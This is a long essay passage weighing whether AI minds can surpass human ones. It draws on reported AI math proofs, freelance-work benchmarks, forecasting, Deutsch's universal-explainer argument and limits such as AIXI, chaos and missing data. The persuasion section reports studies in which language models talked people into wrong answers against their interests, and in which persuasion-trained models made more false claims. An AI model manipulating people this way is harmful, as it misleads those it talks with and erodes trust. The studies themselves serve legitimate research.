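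In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians had worked on it since 1991. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn, in every dimension. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and it was written in Lean, a proof-checking language, a day later.

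The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, was the most famous problem of all. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the standard formula for estimating that count is wrong by only about 3,100. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, and for ten billion it guarantees an error below 92,000. It has consequences across number theory, and there is a million-dollar prize for a proof (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

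On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

A day later, volunteers had finished checking it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the proof's logic. Two of these programs come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept an invalid one.

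### What the mathematical results measure

Yudkowsky accepts that it was reasonable to doubt how much the earlier results showed. AI companies try many problems and announce the ones that work, and among hundreds of famous problems, a few are bound to suit a machine. Solving those would not make it better than mathematicians in general. But he argues, in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that this doubt doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because for three decades people had named that problem in advance as the one to watch. He adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

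That answers most of the objection, though a problem chosen in advance is still only one example. To compare AI with mathematicians properly, we would need to know how often it fails. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. To calculate a success rate, we would also need the number of problems the models tried.

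Alpöge's part in the work also makes it uncertain how far the machine is ahead of people. Konstantin Kakaes's Quanta report contrasts OpenAI's single prompts with the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began in a simpler area of mathematics, then steered Claude towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says a crucial suggestion near the end came from Claude. The proof is therefore the joint work of an expert and a machine. Experts working without the machine had failed to find one for 167 years, but we don't know whether Claude could have succeeded without Alpöge.

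On some problems, people were not far behind. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that only hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his and Alpöge's progress on it, which followed a programme begun by two other mathematicians. Williams reports that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's. So OpenAI's models may have reached their solution only slightly before people would have.

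The Riemann proof looks more like a large lead over people. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio commented that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people could know all of it well enough to combine it, and nobody could write 17 million lines of Lean in a lifetime. At 100 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year, that would take 85 years.

Genewein and colleagues mention a software project in which AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. A team of skilled programmers could have done the same job more slowly, so this is evidence that AI can work faster than people, not that it can do harder work.

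### Ordinary paid work

Machines are still worse than people at a lot of work that isn't very intellectually demanding. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as designing a product, animating a video or building a small game. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

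In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as damaged files, missing parts, or a building that looked different from one drawing to the next. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3 percent, while two other leading models passed about 21 percent.

That is a large improvement in thirteen months, but the freelancers still did better on nearly six projects in ten. They were competent professionals, not the best in the world, so matching them is a much lower standard than matching Carlsen at chess.

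One reason may be that a project fails if any important part of it fails, as in Shockley's account of research. Another may be that a computer can't easily check the result. A program can check millions of proofs or chess games a day, so developers can give their models almost unlimited practice. It is much harder to find out whether a client would like a video.

The percentage can't measure how far above people a machine might eventually go. An agent would get 100 percent whether its work on every project was as good as the freelancer's or ten times better.

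### Forecasting and persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that we can learn much about the rest of life from games. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that there are few real tasks in which human limits matter as much as in chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly those working in teams, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

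Their reason is that some errors are unavoidable. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Suppose an election candidate has a 30 percent chance of winning, given everything anyone could find out. A forecaster who says 40 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better. A perfect forecaster would say 30 percent and still expect 0.21, because the outcome remains uncertain. Superhuman intelligence could therefore improve the first forecaster's expected score by only 0.01.

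However, the chance of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. An election that looks uncertain from the newspapers might look nearly settled to someone who had read every local report in the country. A machine could read them all, and its unavoidable error would then be smaller than a person's.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. Models are now far stronger than GPT-4.5, so the 2025 scores are poor evidence about which side is ahead today. But even a tie would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that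 AI would not pull clearly ahead.

Their prediction about persuasion looks weaker. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people to take a quiz, with more money for correct answers, while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded. Claude was still more persuasive, whether it argued for correct or wrong answers. Quiz takers earned less if they accepted a wrong answer, so Claude was better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests, at least when the stakes were small.

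The human persuaders had a reason to try hard, but they weren't trained, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained people. A quiz taker also has little reason to resist advice about an obscure fact, so getting someone to give up their savings would be much harder.

Language models can become more persuasive than an ordinary chatbot. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, and found that extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive. The models that changed more minds also tended to make more false claims, so part of the gain may come from saying things that a careful human campaigner would not.

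### Where there is room above people

Machines can't outdo people at tasks where the best answer is easy to find. Any adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and then no machine can beat them. Draughts is far harder, but Tinsley came close to perfect play after a lifetime of study. In political forecasting, chance limits accuracy, and that limit may not be far above what the best people achieve, unless machines can find out much more than people do.

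Chess, Go and mathematics leave much more room for machines to surpass people. They have an enormous number of possibilities, only a few of them good, and finding those few requires looking many steps ahead. People can examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Programming and drug discovery have some of the same features, although a new drug takes years to test.

In arithmetic, how far machines can surpass people depends on whether we measure accuracy or speed. In 1980 Shakuntala Devi multiplied two 13-digit numbers in her head in 28 seconds. Her answer was correct, so no machine could improve on it. But an ordinary processor can do the same multiplication billions of times faster, in a few billionths of a second.

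A small advantage can also be worth a lot if someone uses it often enough. Suppose a forecaster wins 52 percent of bets that everyone else wins half the time. Nobody would notice the difference over ten bets, but over 10,000 one-dollar bets the forecaster would expect to make $400, with only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of losing money.

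## Could a stronger mind understand what people never could?

A machine can beat everyone at chess using only ideas that people can understand. When researchers showed grandmasters some of AlphaZero's ideas, they learned to use them. But the astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that human brains may be unable to understand some parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, and that other minds might understand more.

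The physicist David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no mind could understand something people never could. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. A machine might think faster and remember more, but people could eventually understand any of its ideas. Deutsch concludes that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind". Haggstrom (2022) quotes this passage and finds it unconvincing.

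### From universal computers to universal explainers

The argument starts with the universal computer, which Alan Turing described in 1936. Given the right program and enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, by imitating the other machine one step at a time. Nearly all modern computers are universal, apart from their limited memory. Deutsch later proved a similar result for quantum computers and concluded that a universal computer can perform any computation that any physical object can.

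Brains are universal in the same sense, since a person with enough paper and patience could work through any program by hand. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argued that the hardware of two minds can therefore differ only in speed and memory, and that people can add more of both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he said, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

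Deutsch gives a similar answer to the idea that some thoughts need special hardware. Suppose mathematical insight depended on a part of the brain that some people lacked. That part could affect the rest of the brain only through electrical and chemical signals, so a device that produced the same signals could replace it.

A mind also needs software that can create explanations. Deutsch thinks this software can't be limited to certain subjects, because nobody knows in advance what knowledge a problem will require. In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker (*David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker), he gave the example of uranium. Hardly anyone in 1900 would have expected uranium to produce electricity, so a machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

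In a passage quoted in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, an online discussion of the book, Deutsch says that believing in truths only a superhuman mind could grasp amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. He says we might as well go back to explaining the seasons by the myth of Persephone.

Some of these steps are much more secure than others. Turing proved that universal computers are possible, but nobody has proved that people are universal explainers. The comparison with myths is the weakest step, because a truth that only a larger mind could grasp would still have a natural explanation, even if people couldn't understand it.

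### Possible, but only after a million years

Knowing that a computer is universal doesn't tell us how long it will take to do anything. Someone who carried out one step every second, without sleeping, would need a million years for 32 trillion steps. The $10,000 GPU in Carlsmith's 2020 estimate could do that many operations in a third of a second.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects to Deutsch's view, pointing out that universal computers are not all equally capable. Deutsch mentioned to Pinker that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, and Pinker replied that it would be a bad choice for playing video games.

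Deutsch's own field, quantum computing, is an even better example. An ordinary computer can in principle work out anything that a quantum computer can, but with the best published methods it would take longer than the age of the universe to find the prime factors of a large enough number. Much of the interest in quantum computers comes from how fast they could do such tasks, rather than from what they could compute in principle.

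Deutsch accepts that some problems would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve, but answers that people can add speed and memory. The commenter alanf defends this by arguing that if people learn to write AGIs, memory and processor speed can no longer limit what people understand.

But people can build and run a program without understanding what it has learned. DeepMind's researchers created AlphaZero and still had to work out which chess ideas it was using. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. A reader in the online discussion replied that the pencil helps because the important results end up back in Einstein's head, where he can reason with them further. If a machine does all the reasoning and a person reads only the answer, the person may not have understood anything.

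The same reader agreed that a person whose brain was gradually extended with better hardware might come to understand anything. But that person might not be able to explain what they had learned to their earlier self, just as an adult could not explain semiconductor physics to a five-year-old.

### Holding several ideas at once

Working memory is the information a person can keep in mind and use at one time. Most adults can hold only about four unrelated items. This might limit which ideas people can have, as well as how quickly they have them.

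In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many variables people can consider together. They asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on the others. The participants had experience reading such graphs. For example, a drug might help women more than men, but mainly if they are old, and only at a high dose. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three. With five, they did no better than chance.

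People can work around this limit by writing things down and by learning to treat several items as one. A chess master sees a king and the pieces guarding it as a single familiar pattern. Mathematicians do the same when they name a complicated object and then reason about it as a unit.

However, someone has to discover which items belong together. Suppose an explanation depends on how eight facts fit together, and they are scattered through a notebook of 40. There are nearly 77 million ways to choose those eight. A person would normally look for two or three facts that make sense by themselves and build from there. If no smaller group makes sense, the notebook is little help, but a mind that could consider all 40 facts together might see the connection.

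Nobody knows how many important explanations can't be broken down into parts that people can learn separately. The explanations in our textbooks can be, but people could hardly have found them otherwise. So the success of human science is only weak evidence that all explanations can be broken down this way.

Deutsch's supporters can reply that people could enlarge their working memory too. Perhaps they could, but a person who held 40 ideas in mind at once would already have a much stronger mind than anyone alive today.

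### What a chimpanzee lacks

A chimpanzee can't solve the problems of quantum theory, and it doesn't notice that they exist. It sees the sun rise every day and, as far as anyone can tell, never wonders why. People could be in the same position with questions that a stronger mind would find obvious. We can't rule this out by checking our list of unsolved problems, because it contains only problems that people have noticed.

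Deutsch answers that chimpanzees can't create explanations at all, while people can create any explanation. He compares the change to the invention of a better way to write numbers. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but the digits 0 to 9 are enough to write any whole number. A later system might be more convenient, but it couldn't write any whole numbers that ours can't. According to Fourmilab's review of the book, our ancestors made a similar "leap to universality" after they separated from those of chimpanzees. If so, a machine couldn't create any explanations that people can't.

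Patel objected that animals seem to form theories too. A cat may open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the door handle, even if it has never seen this done. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes supply a very sophisticated program for moving through branches and undergrowth, which also works on door handles. He thinks this takes no creativity, whereas telling a story does, and that no cat can tell one.

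Deutsch also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. If so, universal hardware isn't enough to make its owner a universal explainer, which leaves a gap in the argument. The difference must be in the software, and Turing's proof doesn't show that human software is the best kind. If people can explain everything, no stronger mind could understand something beyond their reach, but Deutsch and Rees disagree about whether people have that ability.

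The online article *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests a more modest reason to doubt that a second leap is possible. People may be only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates, with most of the remaining difference due to language, which let each generation build on what the last one knew. If so, the gap between chimpanzees and people would be poor evidence for a similar gap between people and stronger minds, because animals can acquire complex language only once. The article concludes that we might end up with AI geniuses rather than AI gods.

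Readers replied that speech passes on knowledge slowly and unreliably, and that machines could do better by copying whole minds. The evidence about language is also limited. The few children known to have grown up without it had usually suffered severe neglect, so nobody can tell how much of their difficulty came from lacking language.

The chimpanzee comparison therefore shows that a mind can have serious limits without noticing them. It doesn't show that people have such limits.

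### Kelly's objection to the ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of superhuman minds for a different reason. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly thinks machines will be different from us, better at some things and worse at others.

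A good objection to ranking all minds on a single scale is that one mind can be better than another at some things and worse at others. Suppose two minds each have ten unrelated abilities, and either is equally likely to be better at each one. The chance that the same mind is better at all ten is only 1 in 512, so we should expect most pairs of minds to have no clear order.

But the abilities may be related, as human mental abilities are. Engineers also don't choose minds at random. They could take one mind and make it faster or improve its memory without making it worse at anything. Kelly's own list of possible superior minds starts with one like ours that answers faster.

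A mind also doesn't have to be better at everything to be better at a particular job. A machine that is better than a mathematician in every ability mathematics requires will do better mathematics, even if it is worse at unrelated tasks.

Kelly replies that no machine can be the best at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. He points out that machines can lift, cut and run better than we can, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Pinker made a similar point to Deutsch, asking why anyone would want one system that could both fly across the Atlantic and perform brain surgery.

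Trade-offs like these are strictest when resources are fixed. With more hardware, an AI can include many specialised programs and choose between them, much as a language model can use a calculator instead of doing long division itself. Whether we call this one mind or several wouldn't change the quality of its work. But it would still have to choose the right program for each task, and today's agents often fail at ordinary projects that combine several skills, which fits Kelly's description of uneven abilities well.

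Kelly and Deutsch also disagree with each other. Deutsch thinks human minds are universal, while Kelly thinks they are highly specialised and occupy one corner of a huge range of possible minds. Kelly expects machines to help solve problems that human intelligence cannot solve alone, but he prefers to call such machines alien rather than superhuman. For those problems, the disagreement over whether machines could be superhuman is mostly about what to call them.

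### Finding, checking and understanding a proof

AI has recently proved theorems that people had failed to prove. One way to test Deutsch's claim is to check whether people can understand the proofs.

Finding a proof, checking it and understanding it are different things. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was very hard to find but is quick to check. Volunteers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by computer in a day, but someone who spent five seconds on each of its 17 million lines would need almost 12 years of full-time work to read it. Even then, they might know that every step was valid without being able to explain why the hypothesis is true.

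Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives an example of what understanding adds. At about 11, Timothy Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and began by looking at the differences between consecutive cubes:

| Sequence | Values |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6 |

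The differences eventually become constant, and the same thing happens with fourth powers, fifth powers and so on. Gowers failed to prove the theorem, but because he had tried, he understood the subject much better when a teacher later covered it. If a machine had simply given him a proof, he might have skipped that effort and understood the subject less well.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised this concern on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In their statement, published by Tao (2026) as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but call problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

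The medallists say that after someone solves a famous problem, other mathematicians normally discuss the solution, simplify it and connect it to earlier work, until a student can learn it from a textbook. Some of the ideas eventually become tools that everyone uses. They say that AI companies often announce results too quickly for this to happen, without a proper account of the new methods or of the earlier work behind them. They fear that large numbers of "true/false" answers could make it harder for mathematicians to develop new ideas. They also think that AI could improve mathematical understanding if people used it differently.

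The medallists complain that nobody is taking the time to understand the machines' ideas. They don't claim that the ideas are too difficult for people, so their statement is not evidence of a permanent limit on human minds.

Gowers, another mathematician, agrees with much of the statement but notes that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people can't separate solving problems from understanding, because without understanding they can't work out what they need to know next. That would apply to someone who only collected answers from a machine.

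Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is less worried. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen points out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully absorbed. People proved the classification of finite simple groups, but the proof takes up thousands of pages that no individual could completely master. So a proof can be too long for anyone to understand without containing any idea that is too difficult.

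The results so far are consistent with Deutsch's view. The Riemann proof draws heavily on number theory that people had already developed, and nobody has identified a step that a person could never follow. But this test can't easily prove Deutsch wrong, because if people still don't understand a proof after ten years, a supporter can always say people need more time.

### If Deutsch is right

Even if people are universal explainers, they differ enormously in what they achieve. Patel asked Deutsch about the roughly one in five American adults who can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that they could learn quantum computing with the right knowledge and culture, and that their difficulties must come from software rather than hardware. If he is right, von Neumann and an adult who struggles with a deposit slip are equals in Deutsch's sense,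 yet von Neumann did work that the other person will never do. A machine could be equally far ahead of von Neumann without contradicting Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers.

Speed and collective superintelligence are also compatible with Deutsch's view, because he accepts that minds can differ in speed and memory. He would rule out only the strictest kind of quality superintelligence, whose ideas people could never understand, even with unlimited time and every possible aid. His view still allows a mind whose ideas would take an unaided person a million years to understand. For anyone who wanted to use those ideas in their lifetime, that would be little different from never being able to understand them.

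Deutsch's main reply to his critics supports the claim that human intelligence is a low bar. He says people could keep up with any machine by adding hardware to their brains. If that is possible, then so are minds far stronger than any human mind today, and some of them might be people with enhanced brains.

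## What limits would bind any mind?

Adding hardware to a brain, as Deutsch suggests, would not remove every limit on what it could do. For example, its signals still could not travel faster than light. Such limits count against the idea that human intelligence is a low bar only if they lie close to the human level, because otherwise a mind could be much stronger than ours and still stay within them.

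Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | Nothing can send information faster than light |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop |
| Complexity | Some problems take too many steps to solve exactly |
| Ignorance | Measurements are imprecise, and some facts go unobserved |
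| Real time | Nobody can hurry the weather or a living body |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials |

They add that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could do a specific task, such as simulate a whole human brain.

The limits set by physics are far above the human brain's processing power. According to Bremermann's limit, which combines relativity with quantum mechanics, a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10^50 bits a second. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match a brain, which seems to leave room for a roughly 10^35-fold improvement. Nobody knows how to build a computer close to this limit, and heat would probably stop engineers long before they reached it.

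The limit from logic applies to people as much as to machines. No program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the checker's prediction, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Programmers manage without a perfect checker because they can usually tell whether the programs they actually write will stop.

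### The best possible learner

AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, shows what a mind could do if computing cost nothing. Hutter defined it mathematically, in three steps:

1. AIXI treats every environment that a computer could simulate as a possible description of the world. The starting probabilities are the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula, which halve with every extra bit of description.
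2. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence.
3. It chooses the action that leads to the most reward on average across all the environments, weighted by their current probabilities.

AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so, trying something new whenever it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later. No other agent has a higher expected reward across all these environments, weighted by these starting probabilities, although a specialised agent can beat AIXI in a particular environment.

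No computer can run AIXI. To test a possible environment, a computer would have to run the program that represents it and compare the output with what happened. Some programs run forever without producing output, and no procedure can always tell which ones will. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the simplest ones need rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily.

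AIXI is still useful as a standard for learning from little data. Suppose that a series of yes-or-no answers follows a fixed rule, and that the shortest program for this rule is 1,000 bits long. A simplified version of AIXI's predictor starts with a total weight of at most 1, spread over all possible rules, of which the correct rule has 2^−1000. It always predicts the answer that has more weight behind it. When it is wrong, it discards every rule that gave the wrong answer, and these had at least half of the remaining weight. After m mistakes, the weight left is at most 2^−m. The correct rule is never among those it discards, so

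$$2^{-1000} \le 2^{-m}, \quad \text{which means} \quad m \le 1000$$

The predictor will make at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the series never ends.

Every learner also needs a minimum amount of information, however intelligent it is. If 2^1000 rules are equally likely, a mind needs at least 1,000 yes-or-no answers on average to identify the right one, because each answer provides at most one bit of information.

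Today's models probably train on far more text than the minimum needed to learn a language. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has been trained on about 100,000 times as many words as a typical teenager has heard. The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager also learned by seeing and touching things, with a brain that evolution had prepared for learning language. But it shows that learning a language need not take trillions of words. People may also hear far more words than the minimum, since nobody knows how short the shortest description of a language would be.

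### Problems with too many possibilities

A van driver who wants the shortest round trip through 10 towns has 181,440 routes to choose from. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10^16, and with 60 there are nearly as many routes as atoms in the observable universe.

Faster computers hardly help with growth like this. If a one-kilogram computer ran at Bremermann's limit for the age of the universe and tested one combination of yes-or-no choices with each bit it processed, it could test every combination of about 225 choices. A computer with the mass of the Earth could do this for only about 307.

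However, the driver doesn't need the very best route. In 1976 Nicos Christofides found a fast method whose routes are never more than 50 percent longer than the shortest one, provided that a detour through another town never shortens a journey. Modern programs usually get within a few percent of the shortest route. Genewein and colleagues point out that complexity limits in general often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions often work well with far less computing.

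Mathematicians have proved that for a few problems, the computing time needed must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. One of these is finding perfect play in a version of chess on boards of any size. But Stockfish beats every human without playing perfectly.

For many other problems, exponential growth was only a conjecture. The best-known version was the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with a list of conditions that each involve three yes-or-no variables. The task is to find values that satisfy every condition. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to do this grows exponentially with the number of variables.

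In October 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each proved that the hypothesis is false. Other conjectures were disproved within the same few weeks, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026). One was that the number of steps needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow essentially as n^2, where n is the list's length. Alman and Vassilevska Williams found a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a list of a million numbers, the smaller exponent saves only about 1 percent of the steps.

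The result on 3-SAT has no immediate practical use either. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method beats trying every combination only when there are more than 10^10,000 variables, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. The proofs also leave open whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that the new methods are not known to help with, most of which require all the parts of a solution to be connected.

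Even so, many experts had relied for 27 years on a limit that does not exist. After the machines disproved it, a simpler proof appeared within about a month, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Some other problems we think can't be solved quickly may have fast solutions that are too hard for us to find.

### When errors double

In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a temperature forecast doubles at every step, and that the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 1 degree. If the first measurement is wrong by e degrees, the forecast lasts for n steps, where

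$$e \times 2^n = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \log_2(1/e)$$

| Error in the first measurement | Steps before the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| 0.001 degrees | 10 |
| 0.000001 degrees | 20 |
| 0.000000001 degrees | 30 |

If the error in a forecast doubles at every step, a thermometer a thousand times as accurate extends the forecast by only ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. If the forecaster already has a perfect model of the system, thinking harder does not extend the forecast any further.

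The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that limits to prediction also limit intelligence, since good decisions depend on predictions. Sotala (2016) quotes this argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* and accepts that prediction has real limits, but sees no reason to think that people are close to them.

Many tasks also don't require long predictions. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't tell which way it would fall a minute from now, but can keep it upright by constantly correcting its position. In the temperature example, a forecaster who takes a new measurement every five steps, each accurate to 0.001 degrees, is never wrong by more than 0.032 degrees. Averages can also be predictable even when single events are not. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but we can be confident that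 July will be warmer than January.

Chaos therefore rules out a mastermind who plans every move years ahead. It is much less of an obstacle to a mind that keeps watching events and changing its plans, especially if it can react faster than its rivals.

### Facts that nobody observed

Better measurement can't help if the measurements leave out what we want to know. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski illustrate this with an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted answered, and 54.4 percent of those who did supported Donald Trump.

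Suppose the pollsters contacted 10,000 people and 135 answered, of whom 73 supported Trump. His true support was 0.7 percent if none of the other 9,865 supported him, and 99.4 percent if all of them did. The poll alone can't rule out anything in between. Contacting a million people would not narrow this range if the same share answered.

Pollsters normally assume that people who don't answer are like those who do, at least after adjusting for age, education and so on. This reduces the huge range to a single figure, but Dominitz and Manski don't find the assumption credible. A weaker assumption might be that support for Trump differed by no more than 5 percentage points between the two groups. His support would then be between 49.5 and 59.3 percent, so he still might not have had a majority.

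Medicine has a similar problem, because a doctor who gives a patient one drug can never observe what would have happened to that patient on another. Randomized trials can compare the average results of two groups, but some patients drop out or don't take their pills, so data are missing there too.

AIXI would also have this problem. If two explanations predict the same observations, Bayes' rule never changes their relative probability, however much data arrives. AIXI would keep favouring whichever was simpler to describe, and Dominitz and Manski reject this appeal to Occam's razor.

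They conclude that only a different kind of data or a credible assumption can fill the gap, and that current AI shows no sign of being better than people at finding such assumptions, though they don't rule out that a future kind might be. The first part is hard to dispute, but a stronger mind could still do a lot within that limit. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier worked out where to look for an unseen planet from small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune there. Neptune had been missing from the data but had left traces in it that a good enough mathematician could use. People who ignore pollsters also leave traces, such as voting records. A stronger mind might notice more of these traces or think of better data to collect, but it couldn't work out facts that had left no trace at all.

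### Answers that take time

Some data don't exist yet, such as evidence on whether a new drug taken at 50 prevents dementia at 75. A fast thinker might find a substance in the blood that predicts dementia, but somebody would still have to check that lowering its level prevents the disease.

Simulation can sometimes replace an experiment. Genewein and colleagues point out that this works only if the simulation is precise enough, which may be impossible for living things, economies or the weather. Large simulations also take time to run.

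Running experiments side by side is another way to save time. Suppose a chemist needs ten experiments in a row, each lasting three months and each with two possible results that determine what to try next. The series takes two and a half years. If the chemist could plan for every possible result in advance, a large enough laboratory could run all the possible experiments at once and finish in three months. But it would have to run 1,023 experiments instead of 10, and a series of twenty would require more than a million.

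Some critics argue that an AI would learn slowly because it would have to interact with the world. Sotala replies that chess players spend more time studying old games than playing new ones, and that an AI could learn a lot about human behaviour from what people have already posted online. Physics would probably need new experiments, but software security, like mathematics, needs few.

### What makes an expert

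Sotala looked at human expertise to find out how far a mind could surpass people. Expertise depends mainly on recognising patterns and mentally simulating what could happen next.

In a revised version of the paper, Sotala describes a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement that he didn't know existed. He couldn't explain his decision at the time and attributed it to extrasensory perception, but he had noticed that the fire didn't fit the pattern of others he had seen.

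When a situation is unfamiliar, experts imagine how it might develop. These mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps, possibly because people can't keep more in mind, but they can still work well. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change after socialism by considering inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less skilled experts could name only inflation and unemployment, and relied mostly on their political views. The professor's main mistake was expecting unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he overestimated the government's willingness to close failing factories.

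Sotala thinks a machine could simulate far more causes at once, follow several lines of inquiry in parallel, and correct its model after each mistake. Even small improvements might help a lot. In a large forecasting tournament, the superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Many of them spent only a few hours a day forecasting, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else.

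Experts also need feedback to improve, and so would machines. Weather forecasters become very skilled because they soon find out whether they were right. Parole officers and clinical psychologists often don't improve much with experience, and experts' long-term political forecasts have been no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Sotala argues that some of these subjects might become more predictable for a stronger mind. Weather forecasting was itself mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

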